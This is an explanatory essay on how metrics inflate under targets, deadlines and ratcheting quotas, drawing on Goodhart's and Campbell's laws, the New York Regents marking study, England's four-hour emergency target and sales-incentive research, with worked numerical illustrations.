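# How evaluation scores inflate under fixed targets and deadlines

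## What a metric reports and what counts as inflation

Score inflation is the part of a rise in a score that does not come from improvement in what the score is meant to measure. It arises when someone has a reason to care about the number itself, as when a school must reach a set average, a police force must solve a set share of crimes, or a company wants its AI model at the top of a published ranking. Economists and social scientists have written about the problem since the 1970s, most often as Goodhart's law.

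Suppose a town tests its eleven-year-olds in arithmetic every spring, and the average mark is 60 out of 100. The council then promises extra money if the average reaches 70. Teachers notice that the test always has a block of fractions questions laid out in the same way, and they drill that layout all winter. The next spring, the average is 71. If the same fractions appeared on a shop receipt, though, these children would do no better than the previous year's group, because they know no more arithmetic.

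The average mark here is a metric, a number that people use to report how something stands. What the children know is the condition, the state of the world that the metric should report. The 70 is a target, a value of the metric that brings a reward to those who reach it or a penalty to those who miss it. A simple identity connects the first two:

change in score = change in condition + change in inflation + noise

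Every term is measured in score points. Noise is the effect of chance in a single sitting, such as an easy paper or a strong year group, and it lowers results about as often as it raises them. Inflation is the gap that drilling, selecting candidates or cheating creates between the score and the condition the test is meant to measure, and it does not average out over repeated tests.

Suppose a second town's average rises from 60 to 72. Its pupils have learned enough to earn 4 more points on any fair paper, this year's paper happened to be a point easier than usual, and drilling added the other 7 points. Inflation then accounts for 7 of the 12 points, a little under 60%. The council sees only the 12-point rise. It would see the same rise if the pupils had learned 12 points' worth with no drilling and a paper of the usual difficulty, or if they had lost 2 points' worth while drilling added 13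 and the easier paper added 1. A claim of inflation therefore needs separate evidence of how much the pupils learned, for instance from a test that carries no reward.

Inflation can also stay constant. If the drilling in the second town continues unchanged and the pupils learn another 2 points' worth the following year, the score rises by 2, leaving noise aside. That rise is real, but the level is still 7 points too high. The town's trend from then on is therefore a fair measure of its progress, though comparisons with its neighbours remain misleading.

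### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, named Goodhart's law at a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote his original claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He was referring to the demand for money, which is the relation of the amount of money people hold to their incomes and the interest rate.

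Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) tells the story behind Goodhart's law. His work at the Bank of England, published in 1970, had found a fairly stable relation between money and incomes in British data, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years, the relation had broken down for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Banks now competed so hard for large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and redepositing the money, which increased broad money without a matching rise in incomes. The relation for narrow money held. Goodhart noticed that such relations also became unreliable in most other developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

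This is a weaker basis for the law than its fame suggests. Critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy, and Goodhart claimed only that the change in banking explained a large part of the breakdown. Broad money also remained useful as a signal. It surged and fell before price inflation did, which convinced most British monetarists that it was still the quantity to watch. Goodhart called his law a "jocular footnote". In the memoir he also stated it more bluntly, saying that the regularity "will collapse", without the "tend to".

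*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a blog reposted unsigned, adds a point missing from the familiar wordings of the law. An authority that has set a target wants to show that it met the target, and may knowingly ignore manipulation of the outcome by the people it regulates.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell arrived at his statement through the evaluation of social programmes. He published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) but had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, so he has a fair claim to priority over Goodhart. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. He himself described these as two laws, the first about the indicator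 and the second about the activity it measures.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one example, he compared vote totals with census counts in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people in the region trusted the census and suspected the vote totals. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census figures for political decisions, so nobody had much reason to tamper with them.

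The wording of Goodhart's law that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of the spread of audit in British universities. Strathern was building on the work of the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin and, as FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law* notes, was writing about examination performance. She explained what she meant by a good measure in her next sentence, which the blog essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes. The more people expect a certain examination performance, the worse the examination becomes as a "discriminator of individual performances".

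One of these three claims can hold where another does not. Goodhart's is about a relation between two quantities, and that relation can fail without anyone behaving dishonestly. Campbell's requires people with a motive, and it covers damage to schools or courts as well as to statistics. Strathern's can hold without any inflation. If every candidate works hard and truly reaches the standard, the marks bunch together and the examination no longer separates the strong from the very strong, even though the condition being measured has improved.

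### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the mechanisms behind score inflation into four types. In their model, a regulator, who can be anyone who makes choices based on numbers, cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M. The regulator sets a threshold c and accepts anything that scores at least c on M.

In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for high M selects for both high G and lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone and gets tall players who are better than average but seldom the best. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gap between M and G is easy to calculate. Suppose schools' true averages have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, and one year's test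 adds noise with a standard deviation of 6. A school's expected true lead over the mean is then 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64, of its measured lead. A school that scores 80 therefore has an expected true average of 72.8, and an expected 7.2 points of its score are luck.

*Embedded Agency* treats the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since a chooser who knows the spread of the noise can correct for it in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the one variant that nobody can avoid. Both are right, because the correction repairs the estimate but cannot restore the information lost to noise. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's first version of the taxonomy, denies that this variant is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some force under the identity given earlier, because the shortfall comes from the noise term and the chooser has only picked the highest score,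 without doing anything to change it.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches values so extreme that the old relation no longer applies. Robert Wadlow, for example, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so a scout who extrapolated from ordinary players would have wrongly predicted a champion. Sometimes the rule was only ever a rough fit to the ordinary cases. In other cases it is accurate where people tested it, but the world works differently beyond that range. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sudden.

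In the causal variant, the regulator intervenes by changing cases instead of choosing among existing ones, and this moves the metric through a causal path that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. An automatic scorer trained on such answers may learn to reward length, and a developer who then selects for high scores gets longer answers of the same quality. The most direct case is a teacher who alters the marks in the register. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this variant does not require a mistake about how the system works, because the regulator's own action breaks the relation between metric and goal.

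The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. The standard example is a story from colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to kill them for the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to this variant. People in this variant can use any of the other mechanisms, for example by seeking out the extreme cases in which the metric misleads, and in practice the variants often occur together.

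### Effort, gaming and falsification

The taxonomy classifies mechanisms and doesn't settle whether anyone has done wrong. A teacher who moves two hours a week from history to arithmetic because the town tests arithmetic has honestly reallocated effort, and the children know more arithmetic. If the score is meant to measure arithmetic, none of the rise is inflation, but if the council reads it as a measure of schooling in general, part of the rise is inflation because history lost teaching time. Whether a gain is real therefore depends on a prior decision about what the metric is for, and many disputes about inflated scores are partly disputes about that decision.

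Gaming is any action that raises a metric without improving the condition it is meant to measure. Much of it breaks no rules. Campbell cited an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Every placement was genuine, but the count became a poor guide to how well the office served the unemployed.

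Falsification puts something untrue into the record. Campbell's main example was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the case. Outsiders could hardly check, because there was no independent record of complaints. Plea bargaining also raised the rate. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. This example illustrates both of Campbell's laws, because the deals distorted the burglar's sentence as well as the clearance rate.

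It is hard to decide in practice what counts as inflation. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged pupils and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and in a narrow sense they were correct. Most observers found the practice scandalous, but when Campbell wrote, people were still debating whether contractors should be allowed to coach pupils on similar questions from other tests.

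### When the measure replaces the goal

A contractor who teaches the answers presumably knows that the score and the learning differ. But managers can lose sight of the difference and treat the measure as the goal, which Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler named surrogation. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction begins to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers tended to favour the choice that raised the measure even when it worked against the strategy behind the measure. Tying pay to the measure strengthened this tendency, though less so when pay was tied to several measures of the same strategy. The tendency remained without such pay. In later work with other colleagues, Tayler found that merely giving managers a measure can be enough to cause surrogation.

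Jeremiah Bentley's research suggests how gaming a measure may turn into sincere belief in it. People whose pay depended on a single measure first shifted their decisions to improve it, and then came to overestimate how closely it was related to the real outcome, possibly to reconcile their beliefs with what they had already done. Both effects shrank when Bentley let people explain their decisions in words. A manager who has come to believe in a measure this way reports an inflated number in good faith, so an appeal to honesty will not correct it.

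### How strong the tendency is

Goodhart's "law" is a tendency whose strength varies from case to case. Noah Smith, an economics writer quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment*, calls the 1975 sentence obviously false as a general rule. For example, populations that washed their hands more often had less communicable disease, and this still holds after governments promoted handwashing through rules for food workers and lessons in schools. The relationship probably lasted because handwashing itself prevents infection, so getting people to wash more also reduces disease. Smith does accept a narrower claim, that financial assets become unreliable signs of economic trends once a government tries to regulate them.

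In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyzed mathematically how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as someone pushes the measure ever higher. They distinguished a weak law, under which further pushing does nothing for the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. They proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Intuitively, where huge discrepancies are fairly common, an extreme score is more likely to come from a discrepancy than from exceptional achievement. A test on which one trick adds 40 points is therefore more dangerous than a test on which many tricks add one point each.

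A target can also improve the condition, and some real targets appear to have done so. If the first town's teachers had spent the winter teaching fractions in every form, including on receipts and in recipes as well as in the test's layout, most of the 11 extra points could have been real. A rise can also be partly real, as in the second town, where inflation made up more than half of it but the pupils had still learned 4 points' worth of arithmetic.

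## How a fixed pass mark changes behaviour

The teachers in the first town could have taught fractions in every form, but the reward gave them a reason to drill one layout. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when such a reward does more harm than good. In their model, an employer hires someone who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches both basic skills and higher-order thinking, when a standardised test can measure only the basic skills.

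The teacher's pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each point of measured result. In the simplest case, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. If the rate is above zero, an hour on basic skills brings extra pay and an hour on thinking skills brings none, so the teacher gains by moving every hour to basic skills. If thinking skills are essential, the employer should therefore pay a plain salary, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

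This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that workers enjoy some amount of work and, up to that amount, will divide their time as the employer asks. A teacher on a fixed salary therefore still teaches. The result would not apply to someone who did no work without a bonus.

In less extreme cases, some reward for the measured task is worthwhile. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best rate is

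best rate = B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and s is the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker drops for each unit added to the measured task. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8. If each added unit displaces half a unit of the other work, the best rate is 6. If it displaces a full unit, the best rate is 2. If B₂ were 12 in that last case, the rate would be −2, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task. When the two tasks support each other, s is negative and the best rate is above 10. The harm thus depends on how far the tasks compete for the same hours, as well as on how much the test leaves out.

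In this model, pay rises by the same amount for every point. A pass mark instead attaches the whole reward to reaching one fixed score, so it also determines whose results are worth changing.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100 receives a reward worth R. Adding g false points to a score causes the cheater a loss of kg²/2, perhaps from the effort of cheating or the risk of discovery, so each false point adds more to the loss than the one before. Someone who is g points short of 70 gains by cheating if R is greater than kg²/2, or equivalently if g is less than √(2R/k). With R = 50 and k = 1, anyone who would otherwise miss the pass mark by less than 10 points gains by cheating.

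If true scores run evenly from 0 to 100, 30% of people honestly reach the pass mark of 70. Those with true scores between 60 and 70 now add just enough points to pass, which raises the pass rate to 40% even though nobody knows any more than before. People above 70 don't need to cheat, and for people below 60, adding enough points to pass isn't worth the reward. The overall average rises by only half a point, because a tenth of the people add an average of 5 points each.

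Under a smooth reward, with no pass mark and a reward of 0.5 for every false point, everyone would add half a point and stop, because the reward would not justify adding more. The average would again rise by half a point, but the share of people scoring 70 or more would rise only from 30% to 30.5%. Both schemes inflate the average equally, but the pass mark inflates the pass rate twenty times as much. An official who rewards people for passing and publishes pass rates has therefore chosen the statistic most sensitive to gaming.

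Because of the square root, the reward must quadruple to double the range of scores in which people cheat from 10 points to 20. Making false points a quarter as hard to get has the same effect. The position of the mark also matters when scores follow a bell curve, because many more people score just below a mark near the middle than just below one near the top.

### Pupils near the mark

The same arithmetic applies when the added points come from real learning and a teacher is choosing which pupils to help. Extra lessons could lift a pupil at 65 over the pass mark, whereas a pupil at 30 will fail anyway and a pupil at 90 will pass anyway. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, cites Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach's finding that pressure from test results led some teachers to target pupils near a threshold. Critics of English school league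 tables have said that when the tables counted passes at grade C in the examinations pupils take at sixteen, schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D.

If the extra lessons work, pupils near the pass mark really do improve. The pass rate may still overstate the whole school's progress, because pupils far from the mark lose teaching time and can fall behind without changing the rate.

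An organisation already doing better than its target has a reason to let its performance slip towards it, as Bevan and Hood (2006) point out in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care. A fixed target can also penalise an excellent hospital for a few failures while rewarding a mediocre one whose results all fall just inside the limit.

### How to estimate bunching

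Bunching is an unusual pile-up of results just on the rewarded side of a pass mark. To measure it, a researcher has to estimate how many results would have fallen there without the mark. Economists developed a method for this while studying how declared incomes pile up at the points where tax rates change. The researcher counts the results at every score, sets aside a window around the mark, and fits a smooth curve to the counts outside the window. Extending the curve across the window gives the counts expected without the mark.

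Suppose 1,000 people sit an exam. The curve predicts 100 results in the ten points below the pass mark and 10 exactly on it, but the actual counts are 60 and 50. There are 40 too few results below the mark and 40 too many on it, so an estimated 40 results moved up to the mark. That is 4% of all results and 40% of those predicted to fall just short.

The method assumes that results would follow a smooth curve without the pass mark, and that the pass mark changes nothing outside the window. It misses any inflation that affects all scores alike. In the illustration, the smooth reward raised everyone's score by half a point without causing a pile-up, so only a comparison with an unrewarded test could have revealed the inflation. A pile-up also does not show what caused it. Either coaching pupils from 65 to 70 or altering their marks could produce one, although coaching is unlikely to bring so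 many pupils to exactly the pass mark.

### The New York Regents examinations

Dee and colleagues applied this method to the Regents examinations, which pupils in New York State must pass in five core subjects to finish high school. Pupils needed 65 out of 100 in each subject to earn a Regents diploma, though older year groups in the study could earn a lesser diploma with 55. Teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the papers. State rules also required schools to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if they had narrowly failed, with a first score between 60 and 64.

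The main sample contained 1.6 million exam papers from New York City, from the school years ending in 2004 to 2010. Dee and colleagues used only each pupil's first attempt in a subject, because pupils who resit until they pass would also create a cluster of scores just above the pass mark. They estimated that teachers had lifted about 6% of all papers over a pass mark, and 44% of the papers that would have fallen just below one. The practice occurred in every sizeable group of schools. The share of narrow failures that teachers lifted ranged from 24% at the 10th-percentile school to 56% at the 90th-percentile school.

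Only the markers saw the chart that converted raw points into final scores, so pupils could not have produced this pattern by aiming for 65. Honest correction of mistakes doesn't explain it either, because it would have moved some scores down as well as up, and in mathematics and science almost all the extra results were exactly on 55 and 65. City pupils in lower grades also took tests with important pass marks, but the state marked those tests centrally, and the distribution of their scores was smooth around the pass mark.

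Two newspapers published analyses of the pile-up in February 2011. In May, the state banned second marking, and it later barred teachers from marking their own pupils' papers, starting in 2013. The city tried central marking for about half its high schools in June 2012. The table gives the estimated share of papers near the 65 mark whose scores teachers raised in each June session.

| June session | Marking rules | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
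|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks, second marking allowed | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school marks, no second marking | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | None detected | None detected |

The 2012 session allows the clearest comparison, because the trial schools and the other schools held the examinations in the same month and second marking was already banned in both. The share of inflated scores fell to a level indistinguishable from zero in the trial schools, where outsiders marked the papers, and hardly changed in the others. The city did not choose the trial schools at random, though Dee and colleagues found no sign of systematic selection. They could not say whether central marking would have been enough without the ban.

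The evidence doesn't support pressure on schools as the motive. Teachers had lifted 60% of narrow failures before the federal and city governments began judging schools by these results, and they lifted 42% afterwards. Schools that had missed their federal targets lifted 44.1%, and schools that had met them lifted 43.8%. In an experiment that paid staff bonuses for good results, schools with bonuses lifted slightly fewer papers than those without. Dee and colleagues concluded that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that the practice had become a cultural norm. In the terms of the illustration, the reward R can go to someone else, as long as the person who controls the score cares about them.

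Dee and colleagues measured the effects of these false passes by comparing pupils near the mark with higher-scoring pupils, before and after the rules changed. A false pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but it lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10, probably because pupils who passed falsely never went back to learn the introductory material. When the practice ended, the first-attempt pass rate of pupils near the mark fell by 27 percentage points. Within two years of the first attempt, the shortfall was only 11 points, because many had studied further and passed a resit. More of them also reached 75 or above.

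### England's four-hour target

Someone marking a Regents exam could change a pupil's score even though the pupil knew no more or less than before. It is harder for a hospital to shorten a recorded wait without moving the patient, so it is less clear whether a waiting-time target produces inflated figures or real improvement.

In its NHS Plan, the British government promised that by 2004 nobody would wait more than four hours in an emergency department "from arrival to admission, transfer or discharge" (quoted in Locker and Mason, 2005, *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments*). It then allowed for clinical exceptions, and from January 2005 the target applied to 98% of patients. In November 2010, the government lowered this to 95%.

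*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes the pressure on hospitals. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week was fined about $300 for every patient who waited more than four hours, while its average income per emergency patient was about $140. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. Departments installed software that alerted doctors when a patient had waited three hours, and most employed staff to monitor waiting times. The fine was the same whether a patient waited five hours or twelve, so hospitals had the most reason to hurry patients who were close to the limit, separately from any effect of time pressure itself.

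Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes a large national spike in departures just before the four-hour limit in 2007–08. The share of patients leaving in the last 20 minutes before the limit had nearly doubled between 2003 and 2006, as the target took hold. Some hospitals met the target without a last-minute surge because they treated most patients quickly, and very few people waited longer than three hours.

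An official who sees only that a hospital met its target cannot tell how it did so. Bevan and Hood list four possibilities: care may be good throughout, staff may have neglected whatever nobody measured, they may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or the figures may be false. In one of their examples of a defeated purpose, a target required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, and local health authorities in many cases responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. New Zealand's similar six-hour target for hospitals led to false figures, as some hospitals stopped the clock on patients who were still in the department.

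Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted for England's four-hour target. They looked for both neglect of unmeasured work and actions that made waits look better than they were, using data from all 155 hospitals for 2003 to 2006, when waits improved dramatically. Because the data covered every hospital, the researchers cannot have picked out the well-run ones. But every hospital faced the target, so there was no comparison group without it to show how waits would otherwise have changed. The study also rules out only the side effects that the researchers tested for.

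Gruber and colleagues had no untreated group for comparison, so they estimated the target's effect from the bunching of waits around the four-hour limit. They grouped waits from 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013 into ten-minute intervals, excluded those between 180 and 400 minutes, and used the rest to estimate how waits would have been distributed without the target. They found that the target cut affected patients' waits by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who left within four hours only because of the target left an average of 59 minutes sooner.

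Most of that reduction was probably real. Invented times tend to favour certain final digits, and a check for this pattern suggested that less than 1% of the records were miscoded. Almost a quarter of hospitals missed the target by under two percentage points in 2011–12, even though a little false recording could have saved them from a fine. Falsifying results was harder for a hospital than for a Regents marker.

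Measuring the effect on treatment was harder, because the target changed which patients left just before four hours as well as how doctors treated them. Suppose 100 patients would have left in that period anyway, and doctors would have admitted 40 of them to a ward. The target moves another 50 departures into the same period, and doctors would have admitted 30 of those patients later. The admission rate just before the limit then rises from 40% to 47% (70 out of 150), although no doctor has changed a decision. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. If the actual rate is 55%, the remaining 8 percentage points are the distortion effect, which is the change in how doctors treat the same patients.

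Gruber and colleagues found that doctors responded to the target by ordering more tests and admitting more patients to wards. The extra admissions involved little further treatment, which suggests that many were made only to meet the target. Such an admission is gaming, since it improves the recorded wait and does nothing for the patient. The extra admissions also raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the patients whom the target affected, and the reduction a year after the visit was 3%. The version of the paper published in 2023 kept the main estimates of a 21-minute reduction in waits and a 14% reduction in 30-day deaths.

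They attribute the fall in deaths to the shorter waits. The effects on deaths and waits both varied with how ill patients were. The effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were, but the effect on deaths did not. A summary on the economics site VoxEU calls this strong evidence but concedes that the comparisons are not causal.

The mortality estimate depends on whether the patients staff hurried through were typical of everyone who would have waited past four hours. If staff had picked the healthier ones, deaths would look lower before the limit even if nobody's chances of survival had improved. Gruber and colleagues compared characteristics the target could not have changed, such as age, and found little meaningful difference. That makes the result more credible but doesn't settle it, because doctors can see signs of illness that are not recorded. The estimate also covers only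 the effect of the incentive at four hours, given the staff and software hospitals already had. Kelman and Friedman's figures include whatever changes in staffing and software contributed to shorter waits, along with the effects of everything else that happened between 2003 and 2006.

Evidence from elsewhere supports the idea that long waits are dangerous more clearly than the idea that targets save lives. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports on five million British hospital admissions between 2016 and 2018. Patients who waited five hours or more were more likely to die within 30 days, and there was one additional death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed. The waits may not have caused the deaths, because patients with complicated illnesses may both wait longer and die more often. Researchers in Australia compared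 data from 16 hospitals before and after four-hour rules took effect there. According to Open Forum, they found less overcrowding but could not establish whether fewer patients died.

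## What deadlines and rising quotas add

Once England's four-hour target was in force, it applied every week. Many other targets fall due on a particular date, such as the end of a financial year. A deadline makes inflation worse because some ways of raising a score are faster than others. Hospitals need months or years to train nurses and open operating theatres, but a clerk can relabel a case or record a false number in an afternoon. As the deadline approaches, only the quick methods can still raise the score in time.

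### An illustration of a deadline

Suppose an organisation has to raise its score by D points within t months. The rise can come from real improvement r, inflation g, or both, as long as r + g = D. The numbers below are invented.

Real improvement gets more expensive when people hurry. If the cost in each month is a/2 times the square of that month's progress, then improving by r points at a steady pace costs ar²/2t in total, and doing the same work in half the time costs twice as much. Inflation costs kg²/2, as cheating did in the pass-mark illustration, however much time there is. In the cheapest mix, one more point costs the same by either route, so ar/t = kg. Substituting r = D − g gives

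g = Da/(a + kt)

With D = 20, a = 12 and k = 1, the results are as follows.

| Months available | Real improvement | Inflation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 160 |

The score rises by 20 points in every row, and only the share due to inflation changes. Without a deadline, the organisation could make t as long as it liked, and inflation would shrink towards zero. A company that has announced a release date for an AI model faces the same trade-off, as do the officials of a wartime campaign that must end by a fixed day.

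The result depends on inflation being low-risk as well as quick. If strict audits raise k from 1 to 10, inflation with three months available falls from 16 points to just under 6. But the audit has to be a real threat when people decide whether to inflate, and an audit held after bonuses are paid may not be. Some gaming is also slow. Drilling pupils on a test's layout takes months, so a very short deadline rules it out along with real teaching.

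The illustration also assumes that the organisation will meet the target whatever the cost. If missing it cost 120, the organisation would pay 50 or 100 to meet the two longer deadlines, but it would not pay 160 to meet the three-month one. It would miss that target openly and inflate nothing. An impossible deadline can therefore produce less inflation than a tight one, if the penalty for failure is bearable.

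Asking for a smaller gain doesn't change the proportions. With three months available and a gap of only 5 points, inflation supplies 4 of them, still 80%. An organisation that has a three-year deadline but does nothing until the last three months falls in the bottom row of the table.

### Year-ends and quarter-ends

Sales departments are a good place to look for these effects because much of their pay depends on what they sell before a certain day. Sales also vary with the season, such as at Christmas, but companies end their financial years in different months, so researchers can separate the two patterns. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, did this for manufacturers and found that, after adjusting for seasonal changes, their sales were higher at the end of the financial year and lower at the beginning.

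Salespeople who bring an April order forward to March have one order fewer in April, which could explain the low start to the new year. A company that had simply become better at selling would not see that drop. Oyer's pattern also fits staff who work harder as the date approaches and then ease off, or who cut prices to close deals in time. Company-wide totals can't separate these explanations.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, examined the mechanism more closely by studying the deals of one leading vendor of enterprise software, large systems that a company can take years to buy. Kwak, who worked for two firms in the industry, considered the commission plan just about the most important thing to any salesperson (*The Cost of Comp Plans*, 2014). The vendor Larkin studied paid an accelerating commission, with a rate that rose as a salesperson sold more within the period.

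Suppose a salesperson's commission is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on everything above that. If she has already passed $1 million, she can close a $400,000 deal now and earn $60,000, or close it early next quarter and earn $20,000. She would earn more by cutting the price to close before the quarter ends than by waiting, as long as the price stays above about $133,000. A discount that deep would cost her employer about two-thirds of the revenue from the deal.

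Larkin found that salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, and that the mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. The sales were real, but the salespeople used discounts to manipulate which quarter they happened in.

In job training, people can manipulate the date of the report as well as the date of the event. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, studied a large American government training programme in which agencies chose strategically when to report their results. Funders judged an agency partly by how many trainees had jobs when it formally closed their cases, and the agency had some choice about when to do that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 trainees have finished, 62 have jobs, and the agency needs 65%. It fails if it closes every case in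 June, but if it keeps the cases of five jobless trainees open until July, it reports 62 out of 95, or 65.3%, and passes.

Courty and Marschke tested whether this behaviour was a harmless accounting trick and found that it had a negative effect on the programme's true goal, even though nobody's employment had changed and every figure in the report was true. It therefore used up time or money that would otherwise have helped trainees.

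Shifting and false reporting need different checks. A result shifted into one period is missing from the next, so adding the two periods together removes most of the distortion. Adding periods together doesn't expose a false result, because it never happened in any of them. False results also don't cause a later dip unless the person inventing them stops.

### The ratchet effect

Organisations that meet a target usually get a harder one. The ratchet effect, named after a toothed wheel that turns only one way, refers both to the practice of basing the next target on the last result and to the behaviour this causes. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Martin Weitzman (1980) analysed how the practice affects a manager who thinks ahead.

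In Weitzman's model, a manager earns a bonus b for each unit of output above the target. The planner then moves the next target a fraction λ of the way from the old target towards the actual result, apart from any regular yearly increase. An extra unit today therefore earns b now and reduces the bonus in every later year. If the manager discounts future income at a rate i per year, the extra unit is really worth

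effective bonus = b × i/(i + λ)

Suppose the bonus is £100 a unit, the planner closes 40% of the gap between target and output each year, and the manager discounts the future at 10% a year. An extra unit raises next year's target by 0.4 units, the following year's by 0.24, and so on. These higher targets reduce later bonuses by an amount worth £80 today, so the extra unit brings the manager only £20. A manager who expects to move to another factory soon cares much less about later targets, so the extra unit is worth nearly the full £100.

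Rising quotas push scores down. A factory that could produce 110% of its plan has good reason to deliver 101% and conceal the rest of its capacity. The metric then understates what the factory can do rather than inflating it. Both problems can occur in the same economy, because managers with easy plans hold back output while managers with impossible plans exaggerate it.

Weitzman had Soviet planning in mind. The best-known description of Soviet factories is Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with people who had left the country. Managers earned large bonuses for fulfilling the plan and could lose them by falling just short, so they worked under a pass mark, a deadline and a ratchet at once. They asked for more materials than they needed and hid spare capacity as insurance against the next plan.

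Factories also rushed to meet the plan at the end of each month, which Russians called storming. They did little at the start of the month, then worked nights and weekends at the end. They did this partly for bonuses and partly because their suppliers were storming too and often delivered parts late. Most of the output was real, but workers in a hurry made more defective goods and skipped repairs to their machines, which slowed the start of the following month. Some managers also counted unfinished goods as finished, or counted output from the first days of the next month toward the current one.

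Weitzman's planner follows a fixed rule, but the people who set quotas often have quotas of their own. In a draft paper, *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, Benson (2013) used pay records from 244 firms to study sales managers close to their own targets. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and to lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13% to 15% of the cases in which managers kept a poor performer or adjusted that person's quota. A quota can therefore be too low for reasons unrelated to last year's result.

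### When an inflated result becomes the baseline

Basing the next quota on the last reported result does more harm when that result was false. Suppose a quota rises by 5 points a year, true performance grows by 2, and both start at 50. If the organisation reports that it has met the quota every year, it overstates its performance by at least 3 points after one year and 6 after two.

| Year | Quota and reported result | True result | Inflation |
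|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 52 | 3 |
| 2 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 3 | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| 4 | 70 | 58 | 12 |
| 5 | 75 | 60 | 15 |

Each year adds only 3 points of inflation, but the organisation must also reproduce all the earlier points. If the effort required grows with the square of the inflation, as in the deadline illustration, the fifth year takes 25 times as much effort as the first.

False reports also hide the evidence that would have slowed the rise in quotas. Suppose the planner always asks for 5 points more than the last reported result. An organisation that honestly reports 52 in the first year gets a quota of 57 for the second, and reports 54. The gap stays at 3 points every year instead of reaching 15, because the planner bases each quota on a true result.

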